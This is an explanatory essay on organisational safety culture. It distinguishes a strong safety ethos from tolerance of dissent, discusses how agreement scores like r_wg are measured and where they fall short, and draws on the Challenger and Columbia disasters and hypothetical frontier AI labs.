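# Whether organisational safety culture needs tolerance of dissent, and how to measure it

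## Safety culture, and why insiders' objections matter

Safety culture is the set of shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday decisions. The term comes from nuclear power. Aviation, the oil industry and healthcare adopted it later, as have people who study artificial intelligence more recently. It covers both the commitment to put safety ahead of output when the two conflict and what happens to staff who say the organisation is getting safety wrong.

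### Origins in nuclear power

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread quickly, but nobody had settled what it meant or how to assess it. INSAG tried to settle both questions in *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. The group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

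INSAG divided safety culture into two parts: the framework managers build and how staff respond to it. The framework includes a clear safety policy, adequate resources, defined responsibilities and incentives that do not depend on output alone. INSAG wanted staff to be rigorous, to communicate and, above all, to have a "questioning attitude". Before starting a safety-related task, a worker with this attitude asks whether they understand it, whether anything is unusual, what could go wrong and what they would do if a fault occurred.

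All eleven questions on INSAG's list concern the job in hand, and none is about whether a manager has made the wrong decision. INSAG did leave room for that sort of question. It said that supervisors should be ready to respond when staff raise doubts, and that managers should not punish errors in a way that teaches people to hide them. But it wrote far more about doubting the technical work than about doubting managers' decisions.

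The group also expected every organisation to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, made a related complaint in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). He called the definition a "motherhood" statement because it describes an ideal and gives no means of reaching it.

### Culture and climate

Part of the difficulty is the word "culture". Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, separated three levels of culture by how easily an observer can see them. The most visible are artifacts, such as offices, organisation charts, rituals, published lists of values and behaviour in meetings. Next are espoused beliefs and values, which members give when asked why they act as they do. The least visible are basic assumptions, which members hold so firmly that any other way of acting seems inconceivable. In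 *The Three Levels of Culture*, Schein (2010) considered these assumptions the essence of a culture and warned that espoused values may be only aspirations or rationalisations. Hewlett-Packard, for instance, espoused teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

Another of Schein's examples shows how culture can suppress objections. A manager proposes a solution that a subordinate can see will not work. The subordinate comes from a culture in which one never embarrasses a superior, so he stays quiet or even encourages the manager to go ahead. When the plan fails, the manager asks the subordinate what he would have done differently. The subordinate cannot answer without embarrassing the manager, who decides that the subordinate does not care about results. No rule forbade the subordinate to speak, so reading the company's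 policies would not have revealed the problem.

Safety climate is a narrower idea. It refers to what members of an organisation perceive, at a given time, about the priority of safety. Schein counted climate among the artifacts, as a product of the deeper assumptions. It is also the part of culture that a questionnaire can measure. In 1980 Zohar built a 40-item questionnaire for this purpose and tested it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Employees of the same company tended to agree, which suggests that their answers described the company and not just their own moods. The two most important dimensions were workers' perceptions of management's attitude to safety and of how relevant safety was to production. Companies with better scores also had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. The inspectors' judgements are a useful outside check, though they are opinions about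 programmes rather than counts of accidents.

Safety climate is the older of the two concepts, and *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* records that researchers still argue about how it relates to safety culture. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a draft for an IAEA meeting, Schein (2014) pointed out that most culture surveys deal with selected elements, usually how employees feel about their organisation. He also doubted that an entire organisation shares one set of assumptions about safety. Executives, engineers and operators each have their own, many of which come from their professions. On that view, one team in a company could be a good place to object and another a bad one.

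### How organisations handle bad news

Reason wanted something a manager could build. His starting point was that people forget to be afraid when nothing goes wrong for a long time, and that perhaps the only remedy is a steady supply of information about what nearly went wrong. He called the result an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organisational and environmental factors that determine its safety. For practical purposes he equated this with safety culture, and he gave it four parts:

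- A reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses.
- A just culture, in which people trust that they can report safely and also know where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
- A flexible culture, in which control can pass to the experts on the spot during an emergency and return to the normal hierarchy afterwards.
- A learning culture, in which the organisation has the competence to draw the right conclusions from its information and the will to make large changes when they call for it.

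The parts depend on one another because information comes from people close to the hazard, who will supply it only if they trust how the organisation handles blame. But Reason thought workers would see a blanket amnesty as unjust, since a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working while drunk, deserve punishment. British Airways told its flight crews that it would consider discipline over a reported incident only in the rare cases where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training would have acted as the crew member did.

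Besides fear of reprisal, Reason gave other explanations for why people keep quiet. Reporting is extra work, they would often rather forget the event, and many doubt that management will act on what they write. A company could remove all the fear and still hear very little, because its staff have concluded that reporting changes nothing.

Reason attributed most of the difference in passenger risk between airlines to safety culture. Airlines around the world fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet in 1995 a passenger's chance of being on a flight with at least one death varied by a factor of 42 between carriers, from about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million. His argument by elimination is incomplete, because he allowed that national and company resources also play a part, and he did not measure the culture of the airlines he compared.

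The American sociologist Ron Westrum reached a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations handle information, especially unwelcome information. He described three types of organisation, which are quickest to tell apart by how they treat messengers. Pathological organisations revolve around power, and their messengers are "shot", in the version of Westrum's table reproduced in Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies*. Bureaucratic organisations revolve around rules and neglect their messengers. Generative organisations revolve around performance and train people to bring news. The typology is also used well outside accident research. For example, *Generative organizational culture*, from DORA, a research programme on software teams, applies it to software companies.

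Westrum's bureaucratic type is hard to judge from outside. Warnings have no effect, but nobody retaliates against the messenger, so there is no scandal or lawsuit. Many case studies fit Westrum's scheme, but far fewer studies have systematically tested whether the types predict safety, and their results are mixed.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose an engineer at an AI company thinks colleagues cut a safety test short. The plan allowed two weeks for trying to get a new model to help with a cyberattack, but the team stopped after four days, and the launch date has not moved.

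Taking this concern to someone who could act on it is called voice, and keeping it back is called silence. A colleague who never noticed the missing ten days is uninformed rather than silent, because silence requires a concern to withhold. Dissent goes further than passing on information. "The test logs stop on day four" is a report, whereas "we should not launch on four days of testing" challenges a decision that somebody senior has already made.

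Tolerance of dissent is the degree to which people can make such a challenge without penalty and get a reasoned answer from someone able to change the decision. The engineer does not have to be right. Perhaps the results were so clear by the fourth day that further testing was pointless, in which case a manager can explain as much and go ahead with the launch. A manager who thanks the engineer warmly and explains nothing has met only half of the definition. (Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for taking interpersonal risks such as admitting an error, is a close relative with a questionnaire of its own.)

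An incident is an event that causes harm, such as the released model helping an attacker in a way that the remaining ten days would have exposed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as somebody rerunning the test the night before launch and finding the weakness. A near miss injures no one, so outsiders generally learn of it only if an insider writes it down and the company passes it on.

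Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by an insider. It is internal when the insider uses a formal company channel, such as a hotline or a board committee, and external when the insider goes to a regulator, the press or the public. Mentioning a concern to a team leader over lunch is voice but not whistleblowing.

### Why insiders matter at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and much of the evidence about whether those models are dangerous is private. Poor management of a nuclear plant tends to show up in figures INSAG listed, such as unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure, and the number and severity of significant events. Shortened testing of an AI model leaves no comparable sign in the finished product. The evidence is in logs and internal messages, so customers cannot tell from using the model whether it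 was tested for four days or fourteen.

Even inside the company, few people may know about a risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from SaferAI to bring risk management from older industries into AI, observes that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, while people several levels below them create it and see it. Staff may also come across a new hazard by chance during other work. Each layer of management then has a reason to pass good news upwards and hold back the rest, so leaders can end up with a small fraction of the information they need and underestimate the risk in good faith. Campos and colleagues drew this from general experience of organisations and did not measure it at AI companies, but the mechanism is ordinary and it is hard to see why AI companies would be exempt.

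Some of the things that keep people careful in other industries are weaker in AI development. A pilot would be harmed in a crash, but an engineer who tests an AI model is seldom the person it would harm, and the harm might come months later, to strangers, or never. Staff at a nuclear plant agree that the reactor must not melt down, while colleagues at an AI developer may disagree about whether a given risk is real. This disagreement makes it easier to dismiss an objector as someone with odd beliefs, and harder to know when the dismissal is fair.

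The rules are also new. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers. Inspectors who have been at work for a few months have had little time to learn where to look, and they will depend heavily on what company insiders choose to tell them and one another.

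Campos and colleagues responded by asking developers for a "speak-up culture", a workplace where employees feel comfortable raising concerns "without fear of negative consequences". They equated this with aviation's just culture, but their definition omits Reason's point about drawing a line. It also leaves out whether anyone answers the concern. Elsewhere, their framework provides for challenge through a chief risk officer, a central risk team and independent auditors, all of whom are appointed to that role, unlike the engineer with the four-day test.

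The EU's voluntary code for developers of the most capable models is more detailed. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The chapter's possible signs of a "healthy risk culture" include leaders who set the tone from the top, room to challenge decisions about large-scale risks, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, with managers acting on the reports, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities. These are examples joined by "and/or", so a company need not show all of them.

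That list includes both a clear message from the leadership and freedom to challenge the leadership, though it is not obvious that both are signs of the same healthy culture. An organisation's safety ethos is the commitment to safety that its members profess and share. The first question is whether ethos and tolerance of dissent are distinct, or whether an organisation with plenty of one will normally have the other. One reason to expect them to go together is that employees who perceive a positive safety climate are more willing to talk openly about safety, according to *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*. If the two are distinct, the second question is whether safety also requires tolerance of dissent, or whether a sincere and widely shared commitment is enough. The third is whether anyone outside the company can measure the difference, since a developer's staff might raise no objections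 because they have none or because the developer has taught them not to.

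## How a strong safety ethos differs from tolerance of dissent

People in an organisation with a strong safety ethos value safety. Tolerance of dissent concerns what happens when one of them thinks a particular decision falls short of that value. Colleagues can agree completely about how important safety is without ever finding out how their managers would treat a serious objection, so the two ideas need separate definitions and measures.

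### What makes an ethos strong

*Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) divides culture into three components, so a "strong" culture can mean more than one thing. Content is what a norm requires people to do. Intensity is how strongly they hold the norm, which shows in whether colleagues tell one another when they fall short. Consensus is how far members agree. Chatman and colleagues looked for agreement across a broad set of norms, because agreement on one or two can give a false picture of the whole culture.

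The strength of a safety ethos therefore depends on how much people would give up for safety and how many of them would do so, and neither means much until it is clear what they understand by safety. At an AI company, one team may care intensely about protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, while another cares just as intensely about what the model tells its users. If each thinks the other is wasting time, the company has intensity without consensus, which Chatman and colleagues called "warring factions". In the opposite case, which they called a "vacuous" culture, everyone knows what top management values but nobody feels strongly about it. Staff at such a company could recite its safety principles and still feel no discomfort when they saw a colleague ignore them.

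A company's published principles are poor evidence of a strong safety ethos or of tolerance of dissent. *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, summarises a study which found that the values companies proclaim "appear irrelevant" to their performance, whereas companies did better when employees perceived top managers as trustworthy and ethical. The study measured business performance rather than safety, but its finding is a reason to ask employees what they see instead of reading the company's website.

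### What an agreement score can and cannot reveal

Researchers who ask employees need a way to express how far the answers agree. The usual index for a single question is r_wg, which James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, presented as follows:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected if answers were random)

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. If people choose at random among A equally likely options, the expected variance is (A² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. A score of 1 means everyone gave the same answer, and a score of 0 means the answers varied as much as random answers would.

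Suppose two AI labs, each with 100 staff, ask their staff to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that safety takes priority over launch dates. Both labs average 4.2. The table shows one way the labs could have the same average but very different levels of agreement among staff. It also includes a later survey at Lab B.

| | Staff answering 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
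| Lab A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 56 | 32 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lab B | 12 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 56 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Lab B, a year later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 56 | 4.56 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Lab B has more enthusiasts than Lab A, but also twelve people who think the statement is plainly false. They might be cranks, or the team that runs the safety tests. During the following year, Lab B's managers pass over two of the twelve for promotion, and all twelve start answering 4. Nobody has changed their mind about safety, yet the mean has risen and agreement is now higher than at Lab A. Anyone who saw only the last line of the table would think Lab B had the stronger ethos.

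James and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. When everyone leans towards the socially desirable answer, that bias produces some agreement by itself, which the formula does not separate from real agreement. They proposed replacing the random benchmark with one that includes the suspected bias. On a five-point scale, a benchmark with a moderate lean towards the top has a variance of 0.90, and one with a large lean has 0.44. Lab A's score of 0.8 would fall to 0.56 against the first and to 0.09 against the second.

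Choosing the benchmark is difficult. James and colleagues warned researchers against basing the choice on the distribution of answers, because real consensus and shared bias can produce the same distribution. They recommended other evidence, such as having people answer the same questions under different conditions, including one in which they are asked to be honest, or comparing their answers with those of independent observers. Even then, they concluded, "no method or set of methods furnishes an infallible basis" for separating true judgements from bias.

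*An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes other weaknesses of the index. Scores on its version for multi-item questionnaires rise steeply as items are added. If Lab B asked ten questions and got a variance of 1.6 on each, its score would be 0.71 instead of 0.2. That would pass the 0.70 cutoff, which O'Neill traced to little more than a phone call but many researchers treat as proof of agreement.

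The index also tends to rise as the mean approaches either end of the scale, because answers there have less room to differ. O'Neill describes an alternative, a_wg, that compares the observed variance with the largest variance possible at the same mean. Lab A scores 0.69 on a_wg and Lab B scores −0.25, so it separates the two labs even more sharply. But Lab B also scores 0.69 in the later survey, because twelve people chose not to give their opinion and a better formula cannot recover it.

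### Fragility

The fragility of a safety ethos is how much less priority people give to safety when commercial, competitive or reputational pressure rises. Measuring it takes at least two observations, one before the pressure and one during it, and two organisations can be compared fairly only if they face similar pressures.

Behaviour is a better measure of a lab's commitment to safety than survey answers are. Imagine two labs that normally test each new model for fourteen days. When a competitor announces a launch, one lab cuts its next round of testing to thirteen days and the other cuts it to four. The second lab's commitment is far more fragile, even if the two labs' survey results were identical the month before.

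The level of agreement among staff would not have given any warning either. Everyone at the second lab may have agreed in March that fourteen days of testing were essential, then agreed in April that four are enough. As long as their opinions change together, r_wg stays high while the mean falls. A lab whose staff constantly argue about testing could be less fragile, perhaps because it has promised a customer fourteen days in a contract.

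A strongly felt safety ethos can still be fragile, although an empty one seems likely to give way first. People's feelings in a quiet month help predict what they will do in a bad one, but don't guarantee it. For example, someone may be miserable about cutting a test short and cut it anyway.

Research summarised by Chicago Booth found that publicly traded firms were less able to sustain integrity as a corporate value. This fits the idea that outside pressure weakens commitments, and hints that listed companies may be more exposed to it, although integrity is broader than safety and listed companies differ from private ones in many ways. We cannot tell from the definition whether a fragile ethos also leads managers to suppress objections. That requires a causal account, such as a threshold model.

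### The four parts of tolerance

Tolerance of dissent has four parts: permission to speak, freedom from penalty, a hearing from someone with authority, and a reasoned answer.

Permission means that employees may object to a decision, including one outside their own job. Freedom from penalty must cover more than dismissal, because a manager can also punish an objector by leaving them out of meetings or moving them off an interesting project. The hearing must involve somebody who could change the decision. A sympathetic team leader with no say over the launch date does not count unless they take the objection to someone who does have a say.

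A reasoned answer addresses the objection the person made, though it can be short and can disagree. "We stopped testing on day four because the model had already failed every task we set it, and we would resume if a new version passed one" is adequate, and it includes the evidence that would reopen the question. Replying "We take safety extremely seriously" would not answer the objection, because it restates the ethos without explaining the decision.

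An organisation can remove the fear of speaking up and still leave staff doubting that it will act on what they say. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* reports interviews at Johns Hopkins Medicine, which pointed to two features of the culture that made staff reluctant to speak about colleagues' bad behaviour. Powerful people defended their territories in a fearful hierarchy, and staff were unsure whether speaking up would lead to any action. This evidence comes from one institution and concerns personal misconduct rather than disputed decisions, but it fits Reason's point that fear is not the only thing that keeps people quiet.

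Even in a company with thousands of employees, managers can meet the fourth part's demand without writing to each employee separately or spending weeks on a persistent objector. They can answer a common objection once, in writing, for everybody, and decline to reopen a question until somebody brings new evidence. A worse problem is that a fluent manager can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision. A partial check is whether objections ever change a decision. If they never do, either the managers have been right every time or they are answering objections without seriously considering them.

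Of the ideas that overlap with tolerance of dissent, psychological safety is the closest. It is a belief that team members share about the risks of speaking to one another, whereas tolerance of dissent also includes what the organisation does after someone speaks. A team can feel safe with its own leader but have no way to reach the executive who sets the launch date. An engineer may also expect to suffer for objecting, object anyway, and get a fair hearing.

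Just culture concerns how an organisation treats people involved in an incident or near miss, and *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* emphasises repairing harm and learning rather than blame. An objection to a launch plan involves no error by the objector and may come before anything has gone wrong. A hospital could treat nurses very fairly when they report their own mistakes and still ignore them when they say that the staffing plan will cause more.

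Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. This guarantees that someone will speak and protects that person from blame, since everybody knows it is a role, but the same features limit its value. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really held a minority view stimulated more and better thinking in their groups than people playing devil's advocate. Appointing a devil's advocate also does not show managers how they would treat an engineer who objects without being asked.

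Indifference is the easiest of these to mistake for tolerance. A manager may let staff say anything without penalty but never listen to them, answer them or act on what they say. A visitor might find such an office admirably frank. Westrum's bureaucratic organisations treat messengers in much this way.

### Whether strong cultures crowd out disagreement

If shared values made people conform in general, a stronger safety ethos would mean less dissent, so ethos and tolerance of dissent would be distinct but opposed. Charlan Nemeth and Barry Staw argued in 1989 that people in organisations feel "a strain toward uniformity", and that strong norms lead them to adopt the dominant view or at least affirm it in front of their peers. The best-known evidence on whether such conformity harms companies comes from financial results.

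Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study used data that John Kotter and James Heskett had collected on 207 large American companies. People outside each company had rated the strength of its culture by whether its managers often spoke of the company's way of doing things, whether it had published its values and pressed managers to follow them, and whether its policies went back further than the current chief executive. According to Chatman and colleagues, Sørensen found that companies with strong cultures had more reliable results when conditions were stable, but less reliable and eventually weaker results when markets or technology changed quickly. He attributed this to social control, which keeps everyone working in the same direction but also makes it hard to change direction.

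The measure has a weakness that Sørensen himself pointed out. It captures a company's reputation for having a distinctive way of doing things, and it does not directly measure agreement among the people who work there. Nor does it separate companies by the content of their norms. That matters because some norms ask people to disagree. Chatman and colleagues gave the example of Intel, whose former chief executive Andy Grove wrote of "constructive confrontation" and ferocious argument about ideas. Employees who all hold such a norm intensely will behave in very different ways, and an outsider might conclude that the company has no strong culture. (The description comes from the man who ran the company, so it is better evidence of what Intel wanted than of what a junior engineer there experienced.)

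Chatman and colleagues tested whether the content of norms explains when a strong culture helps. In 2009 they recruited employees of large American technology firms through the alumni lists of three business schools. Each person sorted 54 statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine groups from least to most characteristic of their firm, and could put only a few statements in the extreme groups. The researchers measured consensus by how closely colleagues' sortings matched. They also scored each firm on adaptability, a cluster of norms that includes risk taking and willingness to experiment. For the 39 firms with enough data, they related these scores to financial results in 2012, controlling for size, sector and 2009 results.

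Higher consensus was associated with better financial results when the adaptability norm was intense and with worse results when it was weak. The standardised interaction coefficients, which measure how much the effect of consensus depended on adaptability, were 0.30 for net income, 0.20 for revenue and 0.34 for operating cash flow, though the last was significant only at the 10% level. Financial results from 2006 to 2008 mostly did not predict this combination of consensus and adaptability, which is evidence against the idea that success had produced the culture. Firms with an intense adaptability norm and low consensus had the lowest net income and revenue, so encouraging people to break with routine did not help when they agreed on little else.

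The sample is small, and 70% of the respondents had an MBA, so the results may be a poor guide to how engineers saw the same firms. A more serious problem for safety is that "being careful" counted most heavily against adaptability, followed closely by "being rule oriented" and "predictability". A cavalier firm could therefore have scored very well on adaptability. The study supports the general point that a strong culture and varied behaviour can coexist, but it gives no reason to think that the norm that raised profits would also prevent accidents.

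Its evidence on disagreement is even weaker. In an exploratory analysis, Chatman and colleagues found the most conflict in firms with high consensus and intense adaptability, and suggested that these firms used conflict productively, as Intel was said to do. But two of the three statements in their measure of conflict were about honesty and sharing information freely, scored in reverse. A firm could therefore score high on conflict because its staff were secretive, which is nearly the opposite of arguing openly.

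### Culture that causes problems and culture that leaves them uncorrected

Profit is a poor measure of safety, so it helps to look at organisations that failed. *Causal and corrective organisational culture* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2021) reviewed 74 case studies of accidents, corruption and other institutional failures, and found 23 common cultural factors and a common sequence. Culture first caused the practices that grew into the failure, for example by giving a risk low priority or leaving staff without adequate training. Then, in most cases, people missed an opportunity to correct the problem, often because managers did not listen or respond to employees' concerns. Cases in which managers did not heed warnings were more common before fatal failures than before other kinds.

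Hald and colleagues called the first role causal culture and the second corrective culture. The distinction explains how an organisation that is sincere about safety can still have a serious accident. A strong ethos should lead staff to start fewer dangerous practices, but they will still start some, and somebody then has to notice those and get them changed.

Tolerance of dissent is only one part of correcting problems. *Problems in dealing with problems* (Hald, Gillespie and Reader, 2025), a follow-up study of 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020, divides corrective culture into identifying a problem, interpreting what it means and acting to prevent harm. An organisation that welcomes objections can still fail to correct a problem because nobody notices the danger, or because it lacks the money or skill to respond.

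Both studies are limited because they start from failures. People who write case studies and inquiry reports know the outcome, so they can easily find a warning that turned out to be right. Neither design shows how often successful organisations ignored warnings in the same way and came to no harm. The studies support the distinction between the two roles of culture better than they support any estimate of how much either role contributes to risk.

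Putting ethos and tolerance together gives four kinds of organisation.

| | High tolerance of dissent | Low tolerance of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong safety ethos** | Staff want safety and argue about how to achieve it. An objection to a decision can reach someone who is able to reverse it. | Staff want safety and assume that their leaders' decisions provide it. Critics seem disloyal, and mistakes last until an accident or an outsider exposes them. |
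| **Weak safety ethos** | Critics speak freely and get honest answers, one of which is often that the delay would cost too much. | Few people raise concerns, and those who do gain nothing by it. |

An organisation with a strong ethos and low tolerance of dissent is the hardest to recognise. Its staff are enthusiastic, its survey results are impressive, and its leaders may sincerely believe that anybody with a concern would have come to them. An organisation with a weak ethos and high tolerance is less attractive, but an inspector would at least learn the truth by asking. A fragile organisation drops from the upper row of the table to the lower one under pressure, so fragility has no entry of its own.

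### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two space shuttle disasters are a useful test of the table because official inquiries examined both in detail and explained them somewhat differently.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. On a conference call the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued that the O-rings might fail in the cold, and Thiokol at first recommended not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12°C). Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and told NASA that it could go ahead.

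The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) put much of the blame on poor communication. The people who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed position. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known all the facts. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission also criticised "a tendency at Marshall to management isolation" and found that the paperwork for the readiness reviews did not mention a launch constraint that NASA had imposed because of O-ring erosion.

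By this account, the leaders of the shuttle programme cared enough about safety that they would have stopped the launch if they had heard the engineers' objection, and the failure lay in the third part of tolerance. The engineers were allowed to speak and did so at length, but their objection never got past Marshall to the people with the final say.

The fourth part failed too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, recalled in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that NASA accepted the new recommendation "without any probing discussion". The reversal upset him so much that he did not remember a NASA manager asking whether anyone had anything else to say, and he left the room "feeling badly defeated". Even if the manager did ask, silence from an engineer whose bosses have just overruled him is weak evidence of consent. According to the Center's commentary, NASA also put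 the burden of proof on those who thought the flight risky, when it would normally have fallen on those who thought it safe.

Poor communication does not explain everything the Rogers Commission found. Another chapter of its report traces the faulty joint to the early design of the booster. According to the Commission, NASA and Thiokol managers at first did not recognise that the joint was a problem, then did not fix it, and finally accepted the risk of flying with it. Because this took years and involved many people who knew about the joint, it looks more like a safety ethos that had been weakening for a long time than a strong one undermined by poor communication. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, which is a clear example of a fragile ethos.

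*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, observes that the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the best-known challenge to it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She rejected the view that managers knew the danger and gambled. After earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers had analysed the damage together and judged it acceptable, and each judgement became the starting point for the next. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the participants in the conference call followed NASA's rules, including an expectation that engineers would back their arguments with data. The Thiokol engineers' worry about the cold was well founded, but they had too few measurements to prove it.

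The Rogers Commission and Vaughan therefore disagree about what would have saved the crew. If the Commission was right, a direct line from the engineers to the top of the programme would probably have been enough. If Vaughan was right, senior officials shared the same standards of proof and might well have launched anyway after hearing the same weak-looking case. By both accounts NASA had a low tolerance of dissent, but for Vaughan the obstacle was what everyone accepted as a good argument. Her account also implies that for most of the joint's history there was not much suppressed dissent to find, because the engineers who might have objected had helped decide that the damage was acceptable.

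Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, again with seven people on board. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing and damaged the heat shield. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found a pattern of accepting these problems "without sufficient engineering justification", much as NASA had accepted O-ring damage before 1986. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers who wanted pictures of the wing found that they had to show it was unsafe before anybody would obtain them, so the burden of proof again fell on those raising concerns, as it had the night before Challenger's last launch.

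NASA had safety staff throughout, whose job was to provide checks and balances, but the Columbia board found that they had been silent at programme level. After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers Commission had believed that a well-managed system emphasising safety would have flagged the growing doubts about the O-rings. Seventeen years later, NASA had the safety offices and job titles but still went ahead despite doubts about the foam. Appointing people to object is evidently not enough if the organisation has already decided what counts as a problem.

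The CAIB's explanation is closer to Vaughan's than to the Commission's, but it does not independently support hers, because she worked with the board on the part of its report that compares the two accidents. Like Vaughan in her account of Challenger, the board traced the accidents partly to decisions by the White House and Congress about the shuttle's budget and purpose. NASA staff could have tolerated dissent perfectly and still have had too little money. The board also expected the burst of care after the accident to fade, as it does in many large organisations. If a safety ethos is strongest just after a disaster and weakens with each quiet year, no single survey would detect that fragility.

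### Two imaginary labs

In both shuttle cases, somebody objected and left a record. It is harder to judge an organisation in which nobody has objected to anything.

Tolerance of dissent is a disposition, like fragility, and shows only when something tests it. Suppose an AI lab has 200 employees, all hired partly because they shared its founder's views about which risks matter. In surveys, almost all of them agree that safety comes first, and nobody has challenged a major decision in two years. If a researcher objected tomorrow, the founder might listen carefully and delay a launch, or might fire the researcher within days. The lab's history up to now would be the same in either case.

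The employees of this lab have no concerns to withhold, so they are not silent in the strict sense, and reassurance would not make them speak up. If the founder's view of the risks is wrong, the lab could do great harm even if no one there has ever punished a critic. An outside reviewer could learn something by asking how the lab treated the last person who disagreed about a smaller matter, or why former employees left. Hiring a few researchers who reject the founder's assumptions would be a better test and might also make the lab safer.

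A second lab has plenty of objections on record. When one engineer finds a flaw in a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab thanks the engineer and reruns the test within days. Another engineer argues that the company should not train its next model until it can explain a failure in its current one. Her manager replies that the strategy is settled, and she stops getting invited to planning meetings. If asked about tolerance of dissent in general, staff would truthfully give the lab a good score, because most objections are like the first engineer's.

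The lab's leaders have a reasonable defence. No company can reconsider its purpose every week, and the executives and the board are responsible for strategy. Employees who reject the whole enterprise can work elsewhere. That defence would be enough for a decision such as whether to open an office in Tokyo.

Separating technical objections from strategic ones is less convincing where the strategy determines the hazard. A decision to launch before a competitor also fixes how many days are left for testing, so an engineer who asks for ten more days is making a technical objection that only a change of strategy can satisfy. The Thiokol engineers were in that position when they raised concerns about rubber at low temperatures, because the only useful response was to postpone the launch. A lab that hears technical objections but excludes strategic ones will tend to hear only those it can resolve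 without changing its strategy.

The lab could tolerate strategic dissent without giving every employee a vote. It could name the person who decides, explain the decision in writing and state what evidence would reopen it. The second engineer might still lose the argument, but she would still be included in the meetings and know what she had to show to win it.

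## Whether safety needs tolerance of dissent

To show that safety needs tolerance of dissent, one has to connect how managers treat critics with the hazards an organisation fails to remove. If a company excludes an engineer from planning meetings because she objected, she has good reason to complain about her treatment, but her exclusion alone does not show that the company's products are more dangerous.

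### The argument from scattered knowledge

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in many parts of an organisation notice its hazards, and no central office sees them all.
2. Some hazards come to the attention of only one person.
3. People who expect punishment, or expect nobody to act, keep their concerns to themselves.
4. An organisation that does not tolerate dissent therefore leaves in place hazards that it could have removed.

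Managers need to hear employees' objections even though, as a chief executive could point out, people far from the centre see only part of the situation. An engineer who finds that a model can help with cyberattacks may object to its release without knowing that the company plans to release it only to a few security firms. If so, the objection is mistaken, which is why managers should weigh objections rather than obey them. But managers may not know what the engineer found, and they can consider it alongside the release plan only if the engineer speaks up.

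Even a serious hazard may have only one witness for years before somebody else comes across it. For 30 years, a foundry in Tacoma that made steel castings for the hulls of US Navy submarines produced castings that had failed lab tests. Its director of metallurgy falsified the results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy, according to the Department of Defense (2022). The Department of Justice reported no evidence that the company's management knew until May 2017, when a lab employee discovered that somebody had altered the test cards. That employee may not have been the first to suspect something, but nobody had stopped the fraud before then.

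People sometimes speak up despite fear. A co-pilot who thinks the plane is about to hit a mountain has more reason to fear a crash than the captain's reaction. Most concerns at work are less urgent and less certain, and the person who has them is often in no danger. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, cite a survey in which 20% of American workers feared that they could lose their job for claiming compensation after an injury. They also cite a 1990 government report in which fewer than 10% of inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law, said that workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

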